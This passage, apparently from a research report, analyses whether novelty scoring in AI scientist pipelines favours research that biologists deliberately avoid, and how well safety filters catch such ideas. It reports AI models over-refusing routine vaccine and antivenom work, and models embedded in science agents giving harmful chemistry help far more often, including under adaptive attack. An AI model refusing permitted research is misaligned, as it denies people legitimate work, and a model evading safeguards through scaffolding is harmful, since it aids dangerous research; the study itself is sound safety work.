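Ordinary neglect is so common that a pipeline choosing gaps at random would seldom pick a deliberate one. The danger would be greater if deliberate gaps were concentrated among the ideas that novelty checks rate highest. Bias in automated novelty scoring therefore depends directly on whether deliberate gaps get higher novelty scores than ordinary gaps. This is easy to confuse with whether new research is more often hazardous than old research, which does not bear directly on the bias.

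Suppose 10% of studies that open a new line of work are hazardous, compared with 2% of those that continue an old one. If researchers published all of these studies, a literature search would find them, and there would be no deliberate gaps to distort novelty scores. Now suppose new and old research are equally hazardous, but scientists avoid a few dangerous experiments in subjects they otherwise study heavily. If proposals for those experiments average 85 for novelty and proposals in ordinary gaps average 60, the scores favour deliberate gaps even though new research is no more dangerous than old.

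A gap can also be hazardous without being deliberate if nobody has noticed the danger. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* argues that US oversight concentrates on a short list of agents and ignores most microbial threats. A pipeline that proposed a dangerous experiment on an unlisted microbe might be filling a gap that nobody left on purpose.

### Alarms that follow a publication

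Scientists often recognise that a finding is dangerous only after it has been published. In early 2001, Australian researchers working on a contraceptive for wild rodents reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even immunised mice. Rappert recounts that the paper raised fears that the same method might work on related viruses, including smallpox. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes every controversy of this kind up to 2018 as a reaction to a specific finding.

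If researchers hold back after such an alarm, they leave a gap next to a published paper, in a subject active enough to have produced it. Relative Neighbor Density may score such a gap very highly, though a search-based check may not.

Another, more general reason why deliberate gaps probably lie near existing papers is that people can avoid a dangerous experiment only if they can foresee it. That usually takes some knowledge of nearby work. Ideas far from anything in print are unlikely to be deliberate gaps, unless somebody has been working on them in secret. A check that simply rewards distance from the literature should therefore rank deliberate gaps below many ordinary ones. This is an inference, but it suggests that the design of the check matters as much as the behaviour of scientists.

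It is also unclear how often alarm about a study leads to a lasting gap in research. The Australian team behind the mousepox paper did follow-on work that, by their own account, also indicated how to make viruses more lethal, but Rappert notes that it attracted little attention. By the summer of 2014, after the voluntary pause on H5N1 research had ended, researchers had published more experiments that gave viruses new abilities. Those papers, along with safety lapses at government laboratories, led to another dispute and to the US funding pause that October.

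There are hints of longer-lasting avoidance. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* cites surveys suggesting that trainee scientists may be avoiding these areas of virology. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) think scientists have probably become hesitant to propose important research on how pathogens spread and cause disease, because it is unclear how to apply the May 2025 order against dangerous gain-of-function research. They don't estimate how many proposals this has stopped. Even if the number is large, some of the resulting gaps would come from confusion about the rules and so would not be deliberate.

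### Surprise makes concern easier to justify

Reviewers find it hard to object to a study that adds little to earlier work, so a surprising result is easier to call dangerous. Rappert adds that reviews of individual studies direct attention to the latest research, which is often too sophisticated and expensive for most other groups to repeat.

So the studies people call dangerous will tend to be more novel than dangerous studies in general. A list of experiments officially considered worrying can't show that novel research is more often hazardous, because novelty helped put those experiments on the list. The list is also short, and Rappert finds that debates since 2003 have returned repeatedly to the same few experiments.

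The phrase "gain of function", the usual label for this research, is an even poorer guide. Godbold and colleagues found it in the titles or abstracts of 20,099 papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Nearly three-quarters concerned mutations, mostly in human genes, and did not mention a microbe. Machine and human screening left 145 papers that appeared to concern dangerous research, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. The team also knew of 62 papers in which researchers had given a microbe some harmful ability by adding a gene from another microbe. Only a dozen used the phrase in the title or abstract. Some of the abilities were too slight to count as dangerous, but the team concludes that most dangerous gain-of-function research does not use the phrase.

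The preference for surprising results would affect novelty scores only if it created gaps as well as influencing which research is labelled hazardous. It could create gaps if reviewers mainly stopped proposals that departed sharply from earlier work, but journals and funders have hardly ever refused anything on security grounds. Scientists who drop an idea privately may use a different standard. Rappert suggests studying their criteria, but nobody seems to have done so. On present evidence, the preference better explains why hazardous research looks novel in public debate than why a deliberate gap would score highly.

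### Asking for important ideas

Pipelines usually select for importance as well as novelty, and an idea can be important because of the harm it could do. A judge that scores the size of an effect without considering who benefits might therefore rate a hazardous proposal above a harmless one. Most language models presumably treat "impact" as benefit, but dangerous research often has a real benefit to cite, such as a vaccine or better outbreak monitoring.

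This mechanism could raise the share of deliberate gaps among a pipeline's selections even if the novelty score were unbiased. Suppose a pipeline adds a novelty score to an impact score and keeps the top 1 per cent of ideas, and the two scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If deliberate gaps average the same as ordinary gaps on novelty but one standard deviation higher on impact, they are about five times as likely as ordinary gaps to be kept. If they also average one standard deviation higher on novelty, they are about 18 times as likely.

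Other criteria can have the opposite effect. A dangerous experiment often needs a specialised laboratory, trained staff and permits, so it may score lower on feasibility. In the version of the example where deliberate gaps have no advantage on novelty, adding a feasibility score on which they average one standard deviation lower brings the ratio back to 1, and a safety score could push it below 1.

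Current systems may also be unable to pick out consequential ideas at all. *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI tools for research, warns that idea generators may keep suggesting incremental improvements in dominant fields and neglect unconventional ideas. A pipeline with that tendency would propose fewer ideas that break with existing work, including dangerous ones.

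*HindSight* (2026) compared generated ideas with research that scientists later carried out, and had a language model rate the same ideas on several qualities. Ideas rated as more novel were less likely to match later work, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation was −0.22 for impact and +0.25 for feasibility. The researchers conclude that the model fails to distinguish ideas that sound original from ideas that anticipate where research is going. For ideas from a simpler baseline system, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

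If ideas get high impact ratings mostly for ambitious wording, selecting highly rated ideas will do little to raise the share of powerful ones, whether useful or harmful. But *HindSight*'s test, like the audit's set of later-realized ideas, depends on later papers, so it would count an idea in a deliberate gap as a failure however important it was.

### When danger attracts research

Alarm about a hazard can also lead to many papers on it. *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research* (2012), an editorial in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, describes how bioterrorism dominated academic and clinical conferences after the anthrax letters of 2001, while governments made plans that often involved large investments in research. Rappert puts the increase in US biodefence funding in the billions of dollars and notes that much of it went to civilian scientists. The money funded research on the same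 pathogens that had caused the alarm.

Individual experiments have had the same effect. Rappert observes that many experiments of concern led to follow-on work around the world, which researchers justified on both scientific and defensive grounds. A result that shows how a virus might become more dangerous raises further questions, such as whether existing vaccines would still work. As scientists publish answers, a topic that might have been a deliberate gap becomes heavily studied.

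Some of the new biodefence money may have created harmless gaps elsewhere. *Biodefense spending by the numbers* (Miller) reports that 758 microbiologists signed an open letter blaming biodefence for a steep fall in NIH grants for research on bacteria and yeast since 2000. The NIH institute that handles infectious diseases claimed the opposite. If the microbiologists were right, the fear of bioterrorism increased ordinary neglect in neighbouring subjects, which would make deliberate gaps a smaller share of all gaps.

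Many hazards are also old. Since 2005, Godbold and colleagues have collected thousands of gene sequences that published experiments have shown to help microbes cause disease or produce toxins. A proposal to repeat one of those experiments would have close matches in the literature, so a competent novelty check should reject it. In such cases the check happens to act as a weak safety filter, but it lets through hazardous ideas that have no close match.

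The claim that new research is unusually hazardous is therefore poorly supported. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of scientists with varied opinions, which found that gain-of-function research of concern makes up a very small fraction of all biological research. That is consistent with the low counts from journals, but neither source compares new subjects with old ones.

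### Publication counts after an alarm

If alarms led to general restraint, the number of papers on a subject should fall or grow more slowly afterwards. Anthrax and Ebola are a reasonable test because the US tightened control of both pathogens soon after the anthrax letters. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing the most dangerous agents, and a 2002 law required laboratories that held them to register.

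Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, compared research on the two pathogens before and after the laws. The number of papers per year, the number of authors and the rate at which new authors arrived all indicated growth after 2002. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. However, in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, American scientists wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues.

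| Subject | Alarm | Published work | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Letters of 2001, then the two laws | More papers per year after 2002 | Grew |
| Ebola | The same two laws | More papers per year after 2002 | Grew |
| Gain- and loss-of-function research | H5N1 dispute of 2011–2012, then the 2014 funding pause | About 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, with no yearly counts | Unknown |

Other counts support the first two rows. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* found few papers before 1990 and a significant increase after 2000, possibly because of the letters. *Tracing the scientific outputs in the field of Ebola research* found a gradual rise from 1977 to 2014, with peaks in 1996, 1999, 2004, 2011 and 2014. It links each peak to a historical event, so security policy is only one possible reason for the growth. The growth also began before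 2001. *From bioweapon to biodefense* found 2,870 publications related to biological weapons from 1991 to 2000, with the annual number increasing by 250 per cent over the decade.

Growth in research after an alarm may simply reflect the growth of science. *The WHO's critical bacteria list* counted papers on six bacteria in the five years before and after the World Health Organization published a list of priority bacteria. Papers increased on both the three listed bacteria and the three used for comparison. The WHO used the list to call for more research, so this is not a case of restraint. Dias and colleagues made a better comparison for anthrax and Ebola. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they also followed research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. After allowing for funding, they found an influx of new scientists into research on the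 live regulated pathogens, but none into research on *Klebsiella*.

The laws did have drawbacks. Before 2002, researchers published about 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding, and afterwards about 3. The figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6, and for *Klebsiella* from 26 to 17. Morse cautions against blaming the rules for the whole difference, since the study didn't account for the kind of research people were doing or the rising price of animal experiments and high-security laboratories. A few well-known scientists also announced that they would stop working on the regulated agents, and many newcomers did not stay long. But Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's researchers, said there had been no mass exodus, according to a university summary, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010).

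So the number of papers did not fall in either field after the alarm. For gain-of-function research, published counts don't show whether publication slowed during the funding pause. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a classifier to find papers in which scientists had altered a pathogen to make it more or less able to cause disease. They estimate that there are about 7,000 such papers but don't break the total down by year. In samples that experts checked by hand, 58 per cent of the papers the classifier selected fitted the definition, and the classifier found about 80 per cent of the papers that fitted it.

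Even yearly totals from this study would be a poor measure of the dangerous part of the field. Nearly twice as many papers reported weakening a pathogen as strengthening one, and about a quarter of all the papers involved developing or testing a vaccine. Only about 2 per cent involved infecting ferrets, the animals in the H5N1 dispute, so the total would hardly have changed if every ferret study had stopped.

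### A growing field can still have a hole

The same difficulty affects the anthrax and Ebola results. Suppose a subject has 100 papers a year, five of which report a type of experiment that later causes alarm. Funding then increases sharply, the total rises to 300 papers a year, and everyone avoids that type of experiment. A count of papers would show that the subject had tripled in size but would miss the deliberate gap.

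Growth in a subject could even raise the missing experiment's score under Relative Neighbor Density if the new papers clustered around the gap. New papers inside the gap would lower the score, as would many papers with similar wording. The anthrax and Ebola figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that alarms stop research on whole subjects, but only weak evidence against the idea that they leave gaps in active ones.

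Schuerger and colleagues give a reason to think such holes are possible. Researchers use the same procedures to strengthen pathogens as to weaken them, and almost a third of the papers reported both outcomes. An experiment that scientists avoided would thus have many harmless neighbours, including vaccine studies. But the study also found that researchers often can't predict whether a change will make a pathogen more or less dangerous. Scientists may therefore do a hazardous experiment unknowingly, or avoid a harmless one because they fear the result.

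To detect a deliberate gap, researchers would have to track one type of experiment before and after it caused alarm and compare it with similar experiments that caused none. No published study is known to have done this. The 145 papers that Godbold and colleagues identified are too few and too varied to show a trend in any one type.

### Rating ideas for both novelty and risk

The most direct evidence would come from people or models rating the same generated ideas for both novelty and risk. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a correlation between the two ratings. Researchers have studied novelty and risk separately.

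*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested ways of making language models more inventive on 50 research problems. Automated judges rated the solutions for novelty, unexpectedness, applicability and other qualities, but not for risk. The researchers call safety evaluation important but leave it for later.

*SafeScientist* (2025) presents an AI research system designed to account for hazards, including harm that a well-meaning user doesn't foresee. *SciHazard* (2026) is a benchmark that scores how harmful models' responses are across 12 scientific disciplines. Harm scores were more than 32 per cent higher for agents capable of extended research. These agents are good at finding and combining published material, so part of the increase may come from well-documented hazards, which a novelty check would rate as unoriginal. The benchmark was not built to separate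 those hazards from new ideas.

Even if somebody measured the correlation between novelty and risk, it could be misleading. For example, out of ten hazardous ideas, eight might repeat published work and score 30 for novelty, while two fall into deliberate gaps and score 90, for an average of 42. Among harmless ideas, half might repeat published work and score 30, while half fall into ordinary gaps and score 70, for an average of 50. The correlation would be negative, yet ideas in deliberate gaps would score 20 points higher than ideas in ordinary gaps. A pipeline that keeps only the highest scores would select those hazardous ideas first.

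## Can topic filters catch the dangerous gaps?

Even if novelty scores favour deliberate gaps, little harm follows as long as a topic filter blocks the hazardous ideas before anyone acts on them. There are four main kinds of filter. A keyword list blocks text that contains certain terms, such as the names of dangerous pathogens. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The language model that runs the pipeline may also refuse a request because its developer trained it to. Some pipelines include a reviewing agent, which is another copy of a language model instructed to judge safety.

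A filter can act on the research goal a user enters, the ideas the pipeline generates, its use of tools such as databases and laboratory equipment, or the finished paper. For deliberate gaps, the filter on ideas matters most. Suppose a scientist asks a pipeline why an infection spreads faster in winter. A filter on goals lets this harmless question through, but the pipeline may then search for ideas with few close matches in the literature and propose an experiment that specialists avoid. A filter on tool use could still stop the work, but not if people run the experiments.

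### Filters inside AI scientist pipelines

Co-Scientist filters both research goals and hypotheses. In their 2025 preprint, Gottweis and colleagues explain that if a hypothesis fails the safety review, it doesn't enter the tournament and the user never sees it. Another agent monitors the direction of the research and alerts the user to possible hazards.

The developers tested the filter on 1,200 adversarial research goals, which language models wrote on 40 topics. They report that the system "successfully passed all checks". If it rejected all 1,200, its recall on goals of this kind is probably above 99.7 per cent. But the test did not cover the review of hypotheses, where a deliberate gap would appear. The developers also give no false-flag rate, and a filter that rejected every goal would have done equally well. They call the analysis preliminary and offer the goals only on request.

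SafeScientist, the other 2025 design, has filters at four points. The first screens the user's request with Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and SafeChecker, which checks it against 17 categories of risk and returns a pass, a warning or a rejection. A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring. The system turns down the request if either Llama Guard or SafeChecker rejects it. The other three filters monitor the discussion between agents, the use of tools and the finished paper.

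*SafeScientist* reports tests on 240 hazardous research tasks in six fields. Llama Guard rejected 79.2 per cent of them, SafeChecker 84.2 per cent, and the two together 86.7 per cent. Thirty-two tasks got past both tools, but only about 8 would have done so if the tools had missed tasks independently. SafeChecker lets some risky work through on purpose, so not all 32 were mistakes, but the overlap suggests that adding more filters of a similar kind may help less than their separate rejection rates imply.

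In a smaller test on 20 biology tasks, the full SafeScientist system rejected 90 per cent and averaged 4.83 out of 5 for safety. The AI Scientist rejected none and averaged 2.45. The researchers gave every rejected task a 5, so the two tasks that SafeScientist accepted must have averaged about 3.3. SafeScientist averaged the same with its first filter switched off. The filter therefore raised the score by rejecting tasks, and the work it allowed was no safer than before.

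The filter on tool use raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8 to 47.5 per cent when the instructions were malicious, but only from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent with an ordinary user. These tests concerned hazards such as unsafe equipment settings, which have little to do with gaps in the literature.

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on this design in *SciTrace*. They point out that a warning raised at SafeScientist's idea stage never reaches the later stages, so their system keeps a running record of risk through the whole pipeline. It also judges each tool call together with the earlier ones, since individually harmless steps can combine into a dangerous result, and suggests a safer alternative when it blocks something. On SafeScientist's test set, it rejected 92 to 95 per cent of tasks, depending on the base model, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for SafeScientist. It also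 caught 78.8 per cent of the dangerous tool sequences that SafeScientist's monitor missed.

The comparison needs some caution. Swaminathan and colleagues list scores for The AI Scientist and another pipeline, Agent Laboratory, running on the model Llama 3.1. These scores match, to two decimal places, those *SafeScientist* reported for the same pipelines on their default models and only 20 tasks. Such different tests are unlikely to produce identical results. The test set also contains no harmless tasks, so neither system has a published false-flag rate from it.

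### Limits built into frontier models

A pipeline that runs on a commercial model also inherits that model's safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the safeguards that the main developers had in place by mid-2026. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity and cited extra protections around agents that look for software vulnerabilities. Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for weapons risks but took precautions anyway.

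These limits mainly defend against people who want to do harm with known methods. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had not reached its separate threshold for helping experts develop novel biological weapons. When a research gap is deliberate, the user may mean no harm and the missing result may never have been published. A broad safeguard could still block an idea that would fill the gap, but presumably nobody designed it for that case.

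How much a pipeline inherits depends heavily on the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 groups of three. Each group repeated one task with a protein from a human, from a pathogen of intermediate concern, and from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. The team also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95 per cent of the time, while three refused only once in 75 attempts.

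Refusing more often does not mean recognising hazards better. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the two extremes with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 per cent below that of earlier versions. Its detection of dual-use requests had not improved, so it must have been refusing more of the harmless ones. J is an imperfect measure of safety here because the dual-use requests described legitimate work, so refusing was not always the right response. One request was for a protein that binds to a toxin, which might be useful in an antidote.

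### Missed hazards and blocked research

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured both kinds of error on longer tasks. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard became clear only after some analysis of the biological data. The routine tasks often contained alarming words. One concerned molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research.

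The team ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. Refusal rates ranged from 1 to 62 per cent for the hazardous tasks and from 7 to 74 per cent for the routine ones. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates rose together across the combinations, with a correlation of 0.91, which the researchers take as a sign that wording triggered most refusals.

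Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the systems to judge whether a task was safe rather than perform it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 per cent. The researchers call this improvement preliminary, because the provider filters left few cases for the models to judge.

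These rates come from deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how a filter would perform on an average research idea. But deliberate gaps often lie among harmless studies that use the same materials and vocabulary, so such cases may be typical there. The researchers also don't claim that every routine task is perfectly safe.

*SciHazard* covers a wider range of subjects, with 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones. The harmless questions reuse the dangerous-sounding terms but concern defence, detection or emergency response. It tests 31 systems, including research agents built on a language model, such as o3 Deep Research and WebThinker.

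| System | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| WebThinker with DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 0.0% |

A filter that blocks a larger share of harmless ideas than of hazardous ones increases the hazardous share of what remains. In this test, 80 per cent of the questions were hazardous. Dropping every question that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused would raise that share to about 88 per cent, while dropping those that o3 refused would lower it to about 46 per cent. Ordinary research ideas seldom contain alarming words, so the false-flag rate should be much lower for them, and filtering with either model would probably reduce the hazardous share.

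A model can limit harm without refusing. GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions, but its answers had the lowest harm scores among the ordinary language models in the test. This is more useful against requests for dangerous instructions than in a novelty check, where a vague outline of a hazardous experiment may still score well and move on to the next stage.

False flags do the most harm in research close to a hazard. Wintermute and colleagues found that the excess of routine refusals grew with the level of laboratory containment a task required, at least up to the second-highest level. People working on vaccines, antivenoms or disease detection would therefore lose the most work to a strict filter, and they have the strongest reason to switch to a model that refuses almost nothing. If they do, the filters will be weakest in the fields where deliberate gaps are most likely.

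Developers could reduce this problem by giving different users different access. Marshall and colleagues wrote 542 test questions in three tiers: 249 on a narrow set of catastrophic risks, 149 on dual-use research, and 144 on related biology that a model should always answer. They propose that models refuse the first tier for general users and answer the second only for verified researchers. A verified virologist could then work with far fewer interruptions. But their pipeline is also among the most likely to reach a deliberate gap, and the filter would leave the whole second tier open to it.

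### Models inside research agents

A model may refuse less often once it becomes part of an agent. In *SciHazard*, o3 refused 82.2 per cent of hazardous questions, while o3 Deep Research refused 45.0 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 53.7 to 12.1 per cent when the model ran inside WebThinker. Both agents also answered every harmless question, so they were more permissive in general. Gemini Deep Research, however, refused slightly more hazardous questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

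Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested this directly in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026). They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five science agents. Each system had three attempts at each request, and they counted a request as answered if any attempt gave harmful help. The table shows how many percentage points the agent added to the share of plainly worded requests that the model answered.

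| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 answered 2 per cent of the requests alone but 72 per cent inside DrugAgent. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, became no more compliant in any of the agents when given plain requests, but under an adaptive attack its compliance rate rose from 2 per cent alone to between 8 and 30 per cent in the agents. The plain requests are the better guide to an AI scientist pipeline, because a search for new ideas does not normally involve attacking the pipeline's own safeguards.

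Lee and colleagues do not know which part of an agent causes the change. They recommend retesting the whole system whenever its model, instructions or tools change. The requests were also openly harmful, which makes them easier to recognise than a hazardous experiment with a legitimate scientific purpose.

### Hazards on no list

Tests of filters mostly use known hazards. *SciHazard* draws many of its questions from 1,548 controlled substances and most of the rest from documented incidents. Weidener and colleagues sorted proteins into risk levels using official lists, laboratory containment levels and database labels. A high refusal rate on such tests is evidence of good recall for known hazards. Neither evaluation separately measures recall for hazards that no regulator has listed.

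Keyword lists can miss even known hazards if the text uses different words. For example, a filter that relied on the phrase "gain of function" would have found about 19 per cent of the 62 relevant papers that Godbold and colleagues knew of. Real lists contain many more terms, and the microbiology journals that scan manuscripts for keywords also have people assess the manuscripts. Marshall and colleagues included some questions that name no organism, so that a model can't do well just by recognising names.

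A filter could instead look for dangerous outcomes. US policy has moved from a list of agents in 2012 to a list of outcomes in 2026. A filter that blocked any proposal to make a microbe spread more easily could catch an experiment on a species that isn't on any list. But someone would still have to foresee the outcome, and researchers who alter pathogens often can't.

Deliberate gaps are easier to catch in one respect, because someone foresaw the danger. If those people published a warning, as the scientists concerned about mirror bacteria did, a developer can quickly add the subject to a filter. But many of the scientists in the 2007 survey may have kept quiet, and unpublished reasons are as unavailable to filter developers as they are to a novelty check.

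### When the reason for a gap doesn't matter

A filter can block a dangerous proposal whatever the reason for the gap, provided the hazard is clear from the proposal. A rule against opening locks without a key would block the Tarn study whether or not any locksmiths had agreed to avoid it. Someone who has never heard of the H5N1 dispute can still recognise that a proposal to make a virus more transmissible is hazardous. This is a serious reply to the worry about silent avoidance, since many deliberate gaps probably involve familiar kinds of danger.

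Pipelines also tend to state the purpose of an idea, and their proposals normally aren't written to hide anything. Filters may therefore work better on a pipeline's own proposals than on the concealed hazards in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Specialists foresaw the danger from related research, so a capable model might also be able to predict it from the same papers.

The reply is weaker when the proposal contains no sign of danger, as when the Tarn experiment is described as a study of vibration. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and a filter would then have to infer what the result could make possible. Results improved slightly when models judged safety directly, which suggests that they can sometimes make such inferences, but not yet reliably.

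### A filter does not correct the score

A topic filter removes some ideas but doesn't change how the novelty check scores the rest. Suppose the ten highest-ranked proposals in a batch all fall into deliberate gaps, and the filter catches all but the eighth. That proposal now ranks first, so a pipeline that funds only its top idea will choose it, even though the filter had a recall of 90 per cent.

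Co-Scientist partly addresses this, because safety is a default criterion in its tournament as well as the subject of a separate review. A hazardous hypothesis that passes the review could therefore still lose points in the tournament. But the tournament would have to detect a hazard that the review missed, using the same underlying model. If it didn't, the hypothesis could win on novelty and be refined further.

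Pipelines can also produce many versions of one idea. If a filter has a recall of 90 per cent and judges 20 versions independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If it catches or misses all 20 together, the chance is 10 per cent. Real filters presumably fall between the two, because versions of the same idea share a subject but differ in wording.

Blocking an idea also leaves the gap open. Other gaps close when somebody publishes the work, but a blocked proposal adds nothing to the literature, so a later search will find the same gap and score it just as highly. In a field with 1,000 gaps, ten of them deliberate, suppose pipelines fill 500 of the others while a filter blocks all ten. The share of open gaps that are deliberate then doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. The real increase would be smaller, because new research would open further gaps, most of them probably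 harmless. But the filter would have to block the same ten ideas every time a pipeline searched the field, and a single miss would let an idea through.

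## How common is common enough, and how could it be measured?

Even a filter with high recall misses some ideas, so the number of deliberate gaps that reach it still matters. Whether that number is large enough to call novelty scoring biased depends on which of at least three meanings of "biased" is used.

### Three meanings of bias

Deliberate gaps bias scores on average if they raise the mean. Suppose ideas in deliberate gaps average 85 out of 100 for novelty, ideas in ordinary gaps average 60, and the base rate of deliberate gaps is 0.04 per cent. Deliberate gaps then raise the overall mean by 0.01 points. Even a base rate of 1 per cent would raise it by only 0.25 points.

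Selection is biased if deliberate gaps make up a larger share of the top-ranked ideas than of all gaps, which means an enrichment factor above 1. This can happen even if the average score hardly changes, because the pipeline acts on only the few highest-scoring ideas.

Novelty scoring can also raise expected harm, which is the number of ideas a pipeline pursues, multiplied by the share that fall into deliberate gaps and by the average harm from pursuing one of those ideas. Even a tiny percentage may matter a great deal if one mistake could start an epidemic. Expected harm could rise even with an enrichment factor of 1, if a check selected the usual number of deliberate gaps but favoured the most harmful ones. Some of the harm may not require a successful experiment. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, point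 out that spreading an idea may itself create a risk.

### From the base rate to the share of selected ideas

Suppose a field has N gaps and a share q of them, the base rate, are deliberate. If a novelty check selects each ordinary gap with probability p, it selects each deliberate gap with probability kp, where k is the enrichment factor. On average it selects Nqkp deliberate gaps and N(1 − q)p ordinary ones. N and p cancel, so the deliberate share of the selected ideas is:

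share = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for disease. In *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* (Chao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), q corresponds to the proportion of people exposed to a hazard, and k corresponds to the risk ratio, which is how many times more likely those people are to fall ill. Both k and the risk ratio have a ceiling, because neither kp nor a person's risk can exceed 1.

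A topic filter lets through a share 1 − r of hazardous ideas, where r is its recall, and a share 1 − f of harmless ones, where f is its false-flag rate. If every deliberate gap is hazardous and every ordinary gap harmless, the share after filtering is:

share after filter = qk(1 − r) / [qk(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The table applies both formulas, with a filter that has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-flag rate of 5 per cent.

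| Base rate (q) | Enrichment factor (k) | Deliberate share of selected ideas | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1 | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 0.04% | 10 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.04% | 100 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 9.6% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The base rates are rounded from the shares of manuscripts and preprints that reviewers or a model flagged as worrying, but those shares don't measure gaps. The filter's error rates are also round numbers, and measured rates vary widely.

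With an enrichment factor of 10, this filter roughly cancels the effect of selection. Selection multiplies the ratio of deliberate to ordinary gaps by 10, and the filter multiplies it by (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.105, so the ratio ends up only about 5 per cent higher than it started.

A filter blocks fewer harmless ideas for each hazardous one it catches if it runs after the novelty check. Among 10,000 unselected ideas at a base rate of 0.04 per cent, it catches about 4 hazardous ideas and blocks about 500 harmless ones. Among 10,000 ideas that a novelty check has already selected with an enrichment factor of 10, it catches about 36 and still blocks about 500. The number of harmless ideas blocked per hazard caught therefore falls from about 140 to about 14.

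A false-flag rate of 5 per cent may be too high for ordinary research. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that Claude refused to summarise about 200 of 49,683 projects funded by KAKENHI, a Japanese grant programme. Those refusals, 0.4 per cent of the total, were mainly for projects involving viruses or other subjects with possible military uses. If all of those projects were harmless, a filter with the same false-flag rate would block about 40 of the 10,000 unselected ideas instead of 500. But summarising a funded project is a milder request than designing a new experiment, and most of the refusals were in the fields nearest to a hazard.

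### Which input matters most

While the base rate is low, doubling either q or k roughly doubles the final share. The share is also roughly proportional to the fraction of hazards missed. With a base rate of 1 per cent and an enrichment factor of 10, raising recall from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the final share from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent, while lowering recall to 50 per cent raises the share to 5 per cent. Raising the false-flag rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases the share only from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent, but blocks four times as many harmless ideas.

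The base rate is the largest source of uncertainty. The same 1,000 hypothetical deliberate gaps gave base rates from one in 7.4 million to about one in seven, depending on what counts as a gap. The enrichment factor probably lies between a little below 1 and 100, a much narrower range. A pipeline's designers can do little about the base rate in a given field, but they can select less sharply on novelty or improve the filter's recall.

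How common deliberate gaps must be to matter also depends on what "bias" means. The next table uses an arbitrary threshold for each meaning, an enrichment factor of 10, and the same filter as before.

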